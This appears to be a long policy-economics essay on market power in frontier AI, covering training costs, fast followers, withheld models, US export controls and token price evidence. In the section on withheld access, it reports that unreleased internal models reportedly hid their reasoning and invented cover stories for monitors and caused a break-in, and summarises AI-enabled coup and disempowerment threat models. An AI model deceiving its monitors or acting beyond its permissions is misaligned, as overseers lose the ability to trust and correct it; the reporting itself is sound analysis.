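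### Catching up cheaply

A large fixed cost deters competitors only if the market is small by comparison. Goldstein and Salib cite a guess that GPT-5 cost $1 billion to train, and put the cost of answering ChatGPT users' requests at perhaps $5 billion. OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. Goldstein and Salib think a market this large has room for several companies. OpenAI still loses money overall, and they attribute the losses mainly to research and growth. But if a company must keep training new models to hold its customers, that research is part of the cost of staying in business.

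Competitors who are content to be slightly late can spend much less. One reason is that training methods improve. By an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves about every eight months. The other is that capability rises slowly with the amount of computing, along a curve called a power law:

error = k × C^(−a)

Here the error measures how badly the model predicts text, C is the computing used in training, and k and a are constants. Early studies of language models found that a is about 0.05. At that value, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing has an error only 12 percent larger, because 10^0.05 is 1.12. Halving the error would take about a million times as much computing.

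Goldstein and Salib write that a model as good as the world's best is cheap to train six months later. Better methods alone can't lower the cost that much, since six months of progress at Epoch's rate lowers it by only 40 percent. A company that trains its model later saves most of its money by accepting a slightly worse one.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a better model, and reported a training cost of just over $5 million. At Epoch's rate, the cost would have fallen from $100 million to about $16 million over those 21 months, so DeepSeek's reported cost was below the trend. That figure excludes the cost of the research that led to V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had such costs too, and that anyone can now build on DeepSeek's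 research without repeating it.

Tucker (2024), in *How does competition policy need to change*, expected heavy fixed costs to last only briefly. She put the cost of training a large language model at $20 million to $100 million. Her forecast has held up well for the cost of matching an old model, but badly for the cost of building the best new one.

A company with money and a head start can still lose its lead. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had the computers to exploit it, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook the company.

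### Where followers might not keep up

A follower restrains the leader's price only as far as customers see the follower's model as a substitute. Suppose a task is worth 100 to a customer if the leader's model does it and 90 if the follower's does, and the follower charges its cost of 20. The leader can charge up to 30 before the customer prefers the follower. If the follower's model fails at the task, the leader can charge up to 100.

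Goldstein and Salib accept that a leader can charge monopoly prices for whatever no open-weight model can do. How much money that involves depends on the buyers, since an error 12 percent larger may be trivial in a chatbot but ruinous in drug design. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, saw the tendency towards natural monopoly in the most capable models, so the two sides disagree mainly about those models.

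Companies that catch up may also prefer to charge high prices. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares two Chinese open-weight models that came close to the frontier. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60. In July 2026 Moonshot AI charged $15 for Kimi K3, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 and Claude Fable 5 cost $50. Because Kimi K3 used a lot of tokens, running the same set of tests on it cost only 29 percent less than on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it worked at less than half the speed. Taboga concludes that Kimi K3 was a near-frontier model "priced like one." Moonshot soon had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone.

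A leader could also keep its best model to itself. Followers can learn by training on a rival's answers, a technique called distillation, but not if the rival sells no access to its model. Taboga considers it unresolved how well distillation works and what it costs. The power law would still help followers, and so would better methods, unless the leader kept those secret too. But competition can't lower the price of a model that isn't for sale, so the public would have to wait until a follower built and sold something similar.

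Finally, AI might speed up the leader's own research, as in the feedback loop Korinek and Vipra describe. If it shortened the leader's halving time from eight months to one, the leader's methods would improve 64-fold in six months, while everyone else's would improve 1.7-fold. With the exponent above, a follower using the same amount of computing would then have an error 20 percent larger than the leader's, and double the leader's after two years. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, consider a runaway leader highly implausible, and observe that the leading companies have so far adopted each major advance at almost the same time. That is reasonable evidence about the past, when people still led most of the research.

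### User data and differences between products

On earlier online platforms, more users produced more data, which improved the service and attracted more users. In *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, Schrepel and Pentland (2023) expected a similar loop for general-purpose models. They thought early leads could last, even though the ten-millionth user would improve a model less than the first.

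Goldstein and Salib argue that a change in training has since weakened this loop. Until late 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them on more human writing. They now rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Progress depends on engineers designing good problems, which they can do without customers. User data might matter again for jobs such as an electrician's, where a model may have to learn by watching a video feed and directing a person's work.

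Most economists who have studied data's role in competition lean the same way. Tucker argues that each extra piece of data usually improves a prediction by less than the one before. *Contested Ground* (2025), drawing on work by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, describes how data loops protected earlier platforms even against better products. Harvard D3, a research institute that summarised the study, says these loops appear weaker in generative AI. In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gans thinks the outcome will depend on whether companies can trade data with each other, which they may avoid for fear of helping a competitor replace them. By contrast, Aoki sees network effects at every layer of the industry in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026).

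Goldstein and Salib add that models are not interchangeable. One writes better code, another is better at mathematics, and some people find Claude less frustrating than ChatGPT. Many customers will pay for more than one model, which makes it less likely that only one seller will survive. These differences don't make prices low, however, because customers who strongly prefer one model won't leave over a small price rise. By Lerner's rule, that means a higher markup.

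Narayanan and Kapur take a similar view of the price but nearly the opposite view of the products. They find the models so alike, and switching so easy, that they expect competition to push the price of tokens towards marginal cost. But they expect the companies to escape this pressure by selling products built around the model, such as an assistant that stores a business's documents and runs its routines. A customer who changed supplier would have to rebuild that setup. If they are right, assistants could be expensive even when tokens are cheap.

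### Profit as a reward for research

The innovation defence of market power is an old one, and patents rest on it. Goldstein and Salib take their version from Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. In Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model, the inventor of a better product earns monopoly profits until somebody invents a better one still. In simplified form, the invention is worth

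V = π / (r + λ)

where π is the yearly profit while ahead, r is the interest rate, and λ is how many times a year, on average, a new leader displaces the old one. Suppose the leader earns $10 billion a year above its running costs and the interest rate is 10 percent. If a lead lasts two years on average, λ is 0.5 and the invention is worth $16.7 billion. If it lasts six months, λ is 2 and the value falls to $4.8 billion. A model that cost $5 billion to train would then not be worth building. Fast following gives today's buyers lower prices at the expense of the money available for the next model.

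Goldstein and Salib describe a "sweet spot" with enough competition to motivate companies and enough profit to reward them. That result comes from later work by Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues. In Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model, more market power leads to more research, which can be excessive because inventors ignore the profits they take from the previous leader. Goldstein and Salib suggest that roughly four frontier companies, with followers close behind, might be near the best arrangement, but they don't measure where the sweet spot lies.

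More research is also not always better if it is dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models companies whose research creates a risk that all of them share. If every company published its findings at once, none could win by being first, and research would slow to the pace they would choose together. This supports the claim that profits drive research, but in this model the extra speed comes partly from companies ignoring the danger to others. Goldstein and Salib take such risks seriously but treat them as a separate question from market power.

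### A future of thin margins

To illustrate a competitive AI industry, Goldstein and Salib imagine the year 2045. The world economy has grown by 10 percent a year, from $110 trillion to $672 trillion. Four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of it, and each has $10 trillion in annual revenue. Competition holds their profits to 1 percent of revenue, or $100 billion each, which is about the margin of an American grocery store.

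The arithmetic is mostly right. It takes 19 years of such growth to reach $672 trillion, which is 6.1 times today's economy rather than nearly seven times, as stated. Twenty years would give $740 trillion. The four companies' combined revenue of $40 trillion is 6 percent of $672 trillion, and their combined profit of $400 billion is 0.06 percent. But revenue is a poor measure of how much work the companies have automated. If AI does a job for half of what people used to charge, $40 trillion buys work that would once have cost $80 trillion.

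The scenario depends on its margin of 1 percent, which is assumed rather than derived. At 20 percent, the same companies would earn $8 trillion a year, over 1 percent of the world economy. Having four sellers doesn't guarantee thin margins. With the demand and costs of the earlier example, four firms under Cournot competition would charge 36 for something that costs 20 to supply, a margin of 44 percent before training costs. Buyers would still be far better off than under a monopoly, because the deadweight loss falls from 800 to 128. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) also finds, in a Cournot model, that most of the change comes from moving from monopoly to a small oligopoly. But a margin of 1 percent would take almost 400 firms. The scenario therefore needs more intense competition, in which near-identical sellers keep undercutting each other, and this is hard to reconcile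 with the argument that their products differ.

It is also unclear who would pay for research. Goldstein and Salib describe prices that barely cover the energy and computing needed to run the models. If the 1 percent margin is measured above those running costs, it has to cover training too. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that investors will put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. They calculate that recovering that investment within five years at a 5 percent margin would take yearly revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. At a 1 percent margin, it would take $80 trillion to $160 trillion. The innovation defence also needs leaders to earn large profits for a while, so it fits this scenario only if those profits are brief or losses elsewhere offset them.

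The AI industry might not stay competitive. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a collapse like those of the railways could let dominant companies absorb their rivals. Gahntz (2026) describes in *Who Wins AI?* a future in which tokens are as interchangeable as crude oil but only companies the size of Exxon can afford to produce them.

### Chips and cloud computing

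In the scenario, each company spends $9.9 trillion of its $10 trillion, presumably much of it on chips, computing and electricity. Goldstein and Salib leave those markets out because they are older and others have studied them at length. They agree that chips and cloud computing look considerably more concentrated than models, and that a supplier in either market could capture the gains from AI.

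Leaving them out barely weakens the claim that models are not a natural monopoly, but it matters much more for what customers pay. Suppose the monopolist from the earlier example, with its marginal cost of 20, sells computing to many competing model companies that have no other costs. It charges them 60, and they charge the public the same and make no profit. The public buys 40 units and the deadweight loss is 800, just as if one company owned both layers. Competition between the model companies still helps, since a second monopolist would have raised the price to 80, but it can't bring the price below 60.

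*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration along the supply chain, finds that models are the least concentrated layer. Its index adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Model usage scores about 1,150, and scores rise towards the chip-making end. Concentration appears higher when measured by revenue. Ramzanali and Thayer cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88 percent of the revenue from selling developers access to models in December 2025, with Google at 21 percent. Those shares imply an index of at least 2,680. One likely reason for the difference is that people use open-weight models heavily but pay little for them.

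Google also supplies computing to Anthropic and OpenAI and is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it profits even when these rivals win. Ramzanali and Thayer argue that this reduces the pressure on Google to compete. Goldstein and Salib reply that owning several layers can increase competition, as when Google's own chips challenged Nvidia's. Barnett (2026) considers all the layers and sees little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage, since the large platforms compete with one another and with specialists. The OECD is more cautious. Its *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) describes a dynamic market for models but persistent structural risks across the industry, citing Hagiu and Wright's *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* (2025) among others.

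Goldstein and Salib concede that such companies could still be immensely powerful. They don't explain how, but the scenario suggests one way. Businesses that had handed work worth 6 percent of the world economy to four suppliers, and dismissed the people who used to do it, would find it hard to refuse those suppliers' conditions even if the price were close to cost.

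## The case that power comes from withheld access, not high prices

Other writers worry less about the prices AI companies charge than about a company that doesn't sell access at all. If a company trains a model far better than anyone else's and lets only its own staff use it, there are no customers to overcharge and no price for regulators to cap. The company can still use the model for research, trading in financial markets, breaking into computer networks or swaying public opinion.

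When a developer keeps a model for internal use, competitors and officials also get no price signal. They can only guess at the model's value, whereas a price would show them what people will pay for it and give them some idea of how useful it is.

### When a company gains by not selling

A company has reason to keep a model to itself if the model is worth much more when its rivals lack it. Suppose a model earns its owner 1,000 in trading profits while nobody else has it, but only 200 once everybody does, because other traders then spot the same bargains. Selling the model would therefore lose the owner 800. The monopolist in the earlier example earns 1,600 from sales, so it would sell. If a regulator capped its price at 30, it would sell 70 units at 10 above cost and earn 700, which is less than the 800 it would lose, so it would do better to keep the model to itself.

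So a price cap meant to make AI cheaper could lead companies to stop selling it. A shortage of computing power has a similar effect, since a company that earns little from serving customers may prefer to use the same chips for its own research. This motive is possible but has not been observed. Companies now cite safety as their reason for withholding models.

### The role of revenue in three accounts

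Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, ask how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that surpass human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking could make that cooperation unnecessary. One of the three dangers they identify is that a few people gain exclusive access to such systems, either because one company or government project pulls far ahead of the others, or because a handful of people inside the leading project control its best models. (The other two are AI workers that obey only an institution's leaders, and AI systems with hidden loyalties.)

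Revenue plays a small part in this account. Rising development costs may leave fewer competing projects, but people plotting a coup need a capable model and the computers to run it, not customers. Selling the model widely would make a coup harder, because its opponents would have the same tools.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future AI economy with states that get their revenue from oil. A government funded by oil has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated than one that depends on taxing their work. If AI did most of the work, companies and states would earn their money from AI and lose much of their reason to invest in people. Lower AI prices would leave the AI companies with less rent, but they would also encourage employers to replace workers sooner. The comparison has exceptions, such as Norway, which earns a great deal from oil but has kept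 its democracy and high living standards, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a scenario in which people lose influence without anyone seizing power. Companies and governments respond to people partly because they need people's work, spending and taxes. As AI takes over more of these roles, ordinary incentives lead institutions to act less in line with what people want, even without any sudden advance in AI. This process requires AI to be widely sold and used, which is nearly the opposite of withheld access. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which governments or the companies themselves could interrupt.

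Only Davidson and colleagues treat exclusive access as a main source of danger. Requiring companies to sell widely would help prevent the coups that Davidson and colleagues fear, but it might speed up the changes that worry Drago and Laine.

### How companies ration access

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and they perform alike on most work. In a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. But a company that wants the model's full help in testing a network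 for weaknesses has to pass Anthropic's checks, however much it offers to pay.

The first version, Mythos Preview, was harder to get. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic's programme for sharing it, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including large technology, cloud and financial firms. In June, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and it released Fable 5 to the public. For about two months, therefore, some large firms had a tool that their competitors could not buy.

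Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Carbon for less than two weeks. It announced the model on 28 October 2026 and offered it first to a group of people who defend computer systems, with plans to add trusted partners gradually. By then an independent tester already ranked it first of 52 models, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Google opened it to paying developers, businesses and subscribers on 10 November (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). The price for developers had not changed since the announcement, so someone who followed only the price would have missed the change in access.

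The larger gap may be between these products and the models that companies have not released at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said both companies have far more powerful models than the public can use. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones.

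Anthropic already uses unreleased models for valuable research. One of its mathematicians used such a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven for more than 150 years. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that the company's scientists also used an unrestricted Mythos 5 to speed up protein design about tenfold. These examples show that internal use can give a company a lead in research, but they are not evidence that any company has used a withheld model for trading or politics.

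Some people suggested to Mills a middle course, in which companies keep their best models internal and offer the public products built on them for business, science or mathematics. Regulators would then see a price for the product but not for the model, and the company would decide which uses of the model the public could buy.

### What restriction does for safety

The safety case for restricting access is strong in cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a publicly known Windows flaw. Many organisations take days or weeks to install a fix after a flaw becomes public, so an attacker with this model would have plenty of time to exploit it. Giving defenders the model first lets them find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same help. OpenAI also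 gives only vetted researchers, government partners and companies unrestricted access to its models for cybersecurity.

Restricting access to models works less well against dangers that start inside the company. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent cover stories for the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

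Restricting access to a model also doesn't protect anyone from its owner. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the most dangerous capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has them alone. Glasswing does this to some extent, but Anthropic chose the partners and could presumably drop them.

### From profit to power

Withheld models cost money to train and run but bring in no revenue, so their owner has to pay for them with income from its other products, another line of business or investors' money. Pricing power helps with all three, and it helps with the last because investors will pay for profits a company hasn't yet earned. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that a May 2026 funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Investors who bought in at that valuation must expect very large profits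 from somewhere.

The technology giants' investments in AI are good evidence that companies use profits to buy computing power and stakes in other companies. Computing power matters even more for a withheld model than for a public one, because the number of copies the owner can run at once depends on its supply of chips.

The effect of lobbying is harder to judge. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes an industry that had relied heavily on President Trump's hands-off approach to AI and was shocked by a plan to vet new models. Lobbying may have helped the industry earlier, in May 2025, when the administration announced that it would scrap an AI export rule it called a burden on companies. But the administration might have done so anyway, and a year later the industry's support didn't protect it from the vetting plan.

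### Dependence and the threat to cut off supply

A provider can also gain power by threatening to stop serving a customer. Suppose again that one business accounts for all the demand in the linear example, has no other supplier, and pays only a usage fee. The table shows what each side would lose if the provider cut off supply.

| Price | Units bought | Buyer's loss | Seller's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
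| 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 |

At the monopoly price of 60, a cut-off would hurt the seller twice as much as the buyer, so the buyer has some reason to doubt the threat. At a price equal to marginal cost, the seller would lose nothing by cutting the buyer off, while the buyer would lose 3,200. A regulator who only capped the price would therefore make the threat more credible and more frightening.

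Competition lowers the price without this side effect. If a rival offered an equally good model at 25, a buyer who had been paying 20 would lose only about 388 by switching. Only a low price that comes from rivals, rather than from a regulator or the seller's own choice, is a sign that customers can leave. The figures leave out the cost of switching, which would add to the buyer's loss at any price.

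A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows how much alternatives matter. Bove reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk." The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that OpenAI signed its own contract for AI services on classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. Anthropic refused on principle, but a supplier with worse motives would have met the same obstacle, because its customer could also have gone to someone else.

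Evidence of dependence on a single AI model is still limited. On 12 June 2026, customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and all of Anthropic's other models kept working, as did its competitors'. A sudden loss after years of use would be a much better test of dependence.

### Favouring some customers over others

A provider that can choose its customers can reward its friends and punish its rivals. This takes market power, because a customer offered poor terms by one of many similar sellers can buy from another. The seller can refuse a customer without saying so, by quoting a price too high for anyone to accept. In the linear example, nobody buys at a price of 100, so a seller could quote 100 to a competitor and 20 to a friend. A legal duty to supply and a limit on the price would therefore each achieve little without the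 other.

Companies choose who gets their strongest models. So far, the reasons they have published concern security, and Anthropic charges the same for Mythos as for Fable, which suggests that extra income is not the aim. The choice can still affect competition, because a bank or cloud company that gets a better model two months early can repair its systems and learn to use the model before its rivals do. None of the reports on these programmes shows that a company refused a qualified applicant in order to hurt a competitor. That would be hard to prove, because the company could always say it doubted the applicant's security.

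### The state as a counter-power

Governments can restrain a powerful provider if they can make it obey, and the events of June 2026 suggest that the United States can. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, wherever they were, could access Fable or Mythos. The letter covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

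The government was apparently concerned that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other companies' models could find too, but it obeyed within hours. About two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 1 July Fable was available worldwide again. In return, according to Bove, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's priorities. Anthropic was worth nearly a trillion dollars, but its wealth may have made it more obedient, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and could not risk a long fight.

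On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The broad release had to wait until the administration approved it in July. The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system in all but name, although the president had said in his executive order of 2 June that he did not intend to create one.

These events reassure only people who trust the officials involved. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* finds that the Commerce Department regularly sends such private letters about chip exports to China but had never issued one this broad, and that it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior official told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't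 require them to. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, had already warned that the June executive order relied on broad discretion and avoided the ordinary rulemaking process.

Officials could also use the power to approve customers to favor their political allies. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly granting one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the rules that might prevent it are also secret. In October 2026 the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models the framework covered. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to stage a coup with AI, so moving control from a company to a president may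 only change who has exclusive access.

Other countries had no such power. Their citizens and businesses lost Fable because of a decision in Washington and had to wait for Washington to reverse it. This is a more severe form of the dependence that Korinek and Vipra describe in Europe, and a lower price would not have reduced it.

The order also left a gap for models kept in-house. As Anthropic described it, the order barred foreign nationals, so American employees could go on using both models. For a time, the government therefore took the models away from the public but left them with their owner. Export controls and release approvals apply when a model leaves the company. To restrain a company that never releases its best model, a government would need to know that the model exists and have authority over how the company uses it.

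## Evidence on the prices of AI models

AI companies publish what they charge for a million tokens but rarely what those tokens cost to supply, so there is plenty of evidence on prices and much less on markups. A given level of capability has become far cheaper since 2023, but customers still pay much more for some models than for others that score equally well. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its prices are well above the cost of answering requests.

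### How fast prices have fallen

The OECD calculates a quality-adjusted price index for language models by comparing each model's price per token over the cloud with its score on a weighted set of common benchmarks. The index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD's June 2026 brief. Prices fell for every use it examined, including coding. Over the same period, the number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47.

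The brief also describes an "AI economic frontier," which is the best performance available at each price. Eight developers now have a model on this frontier, up from only two developers three years earlier, and they tend to stay there for only a few months. This is good evidence of rivalry, but the leading company may have fewer than seven close competitors. A weak model is also on the frontier if no better model is available at its price, and it can't serve a customer who needs the strongest model.

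In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall more than 300-fold over the 27 months covered by the OECD's index, which fell about five-fold. The two probably differ because Epoch tracks the cost of one fixed level of performance, which can fall sharply when a single cheap model reaches that level, while the OECD combines prices from across the market.

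Earlier estimates vary just as much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices for a given performance fell by between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set. A business budgeting for next year would have to know which of these cases its own work resembles.

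Cheaper capability hasn't necessarily meant a lower average price, because customers move to better models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies usage on Microsoft's cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's (2025) summary of a talk by Fradkin about this research, the average price per token, weighted by use, stayed fairly flat while the price of a given level of intelligence fell. A later version for an economics journal, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, puts that fall at roughly a thousandfold. During 2025 the score of the typical model in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44, according to a passage from the journal article in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Because many customers will not stay with last year's model, a markup on the best models matters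 even when last year's is nearly free.

Average prices can also fall without any company cutting its prices, if customers switch to cheaper models. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price, again weighted by use, was 39 percent lower in November than in October, and that spending rose by 8 percent. It attributes this to sharper price competition, but it also mentions growing use of two Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. It doesn't name the source of its figures.

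A shift towards cheap models could produce the same numbers. Suppose customers buy 50 million tokens in October from a model that costs $10 per million, and 50 million from one that costs 50 cents per million. In November they again buy 50 million from the expensive model, but 129 million from the cheap one. Use rises by 79 percent, the average price falls by 40 percent and spending rises by 8 percent, although neither model's price has changed. The November figures are therefore weak evidence that any seller's markup shrank, though they are good evidence that cheap models are attracting a lot of new work.

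### The most capable models

Prices at the top of the market have followed a different pattern. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) divides 60 prices from 2020 to 2026 into three groups and fits a curve of steady decline to each group.

| Price per million input tokens | Prices in the sample | Time for the price to halve | Variation that the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $0.50 | 23 | 1.1 years | 19% |
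| $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.5 years | 31% |
| Over $5 | 12 | 3.6 years | 3% |

The most expensive group has no clear price trend. It contains only 12 prices, and the fitted curve explains almost none of the variation in them. Du concludes that the steady decline in prices does not extend to flagship models, meaning each company's best.

That conclusion depends partly on how Du forms the groups. A flagship whose price drops below $5 leaves the top group, and its later, lower prices count towards the middle one. Du's example of decline in the middle group begins with GPT-4, which cost $30 when it was the best model in the world, and ends two years later with GPT-4.1 at $2. Each new flagship starts at a high price, so the frontier has stayed expensive, but the price of any particular flagship's abilities has fallen. Starting prices can also come down. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cost a fifth less per output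 token than Fable 5.

Du also finds a large premium for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their price per token averaged 31.5 times that of other models over the four quarters from the third quarter of 2024 to the second of 2025. The quarterly ratios varied widely, at 83.3, 18.8, 0.51 and 23.4, and Du names only one reasoning model for each quarter. The average is not a reliable guide to the premium in 2026.

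The third ratio is the most interesting. In early 2025 DeepSeek sold its R1 model for $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du argues that the premium must have come from market power, since nobody could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. That is plausible, though DeepSeek may have had lower costs than OpenAI, or sold at a loss. DeepSeek's price showed that the high price was vulnerable to competition but didn't end the premium, which was back to 23 times when OpenAI launched o3 at $10 the next quarter.

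In a sample of 18 models, Du finds that a model costing one percent more to train sells for about 0.43 percent more per token. Du takes this to mean that companies pass on part of their training costs, but money already spent does not change which price is most profitable. It is more likely that models that cost more to train tend to be better, so buyers will pay more for them, and larger, so they cost more to run.

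### Market shares and switching

Customers have more suppliers to choose from than they did. Du had no data on sales volumes, but estimated from proxies that OpenAI's share of the market fell from 65 percent in early 2023 to 34 percent in early 2026, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13 percent within 18 months. On these estimates, the concentration index, which is the sum of squared market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086, equivalent to a change from about two equal-sized companies to about five. The figure of 2,086 lies between the two given earlier for models, about 1,150 by usage and at least 2,680 by revenue.

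Du calls the market "moderately concentrated" because American competition authorities used to set the threshold for high concentration at 2,500. Their 2023 guidelines lowered it to 1,800, and the market is still highly concentrated by that standard. Five equal companies would not guarantee prices near cost either, as the earlier Cournot example with four firms showed.

The leading AI models and their makers change often, and no model is best for every use, according to Demirer and colleagues' *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. The paper also contains the most direct evidence on how strongly customers respond to price. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same intelligence score. Yet they consistently handled less than 30 percent of tokens, according to whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. If benchmark scores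 captured everything buyers wanted, nearly all buyers should have switched. Many evidently value something else about closed models, perhaps reliability or support, enough to pay ten times as much.

These data come largely from OpenRouter. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market. But its customers can probably change models more easily than most, because they reach all the models through one service. If even these customers stay with expensive models, companies that have built their systems around a single provider are unlikely to be more sensitive to price.

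In an earlier paper, Fradkin (2025) found that applications often use several models at once. Customers may be keeping a second supplier ready, and would leave at the first price rise. Or each model may do a job that the others do less well, in which case every supplier has some customers it can overcharge. Fradkin leans towards the second explanation and concludes that providers may keep some pricing power despite rapid technical progress.

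How long that power lasts depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka estimates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale in early December 2026, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the lag at a year or less. Epoch AI infers that a company would struggle to keep an advantage if its models' capability stayed the same.

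A three-month lag limits the price of each model but not necessarily the leader's profits. If the leader releases something better every three months, it always has one product that nobody can match, and the followers compete only with products it has already replaced. Raschka's figure also covers only models on sale, so it leaves out any lead the companies have in models they haven't released.

### Markups and margins

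A model's markup can be large even after its price falls, because costs have been falling too. Suppose the price drops from $10 to $2 per million tokens, an 80 percent fall like the one in the OECD's index. If the cost of supplying those tokens drops from $8 to 50 cents, the Lerner index, which measures the markup as a share of the price, rises from 0.2 to 0.75, even though buyers are much better off.

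The size of the fall in prices is a little more informative than its direction. If demand is a straight line, as in the earlier example, lower costs could at most halve a monopolist's price, so an 80 percent fall would also require some competition. But if demand has constant elasticity, lower costs alone could produce a fall of that size.

Costs have fallen for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) explains that cost also depends on how busy the chips are, because a provider that answers many customers' requests together can spread the cost of reading the model from memory across them. PitchBook points out that a price cut without such savings comes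 out of the provider's margin, so a lower price may reflect better engineering or a subsidy. In November 2026, rents for AI chips outside the largest clouds rose while average model prices fell, so cheaper hardware is an unlikely cause of that month's fall in prices.

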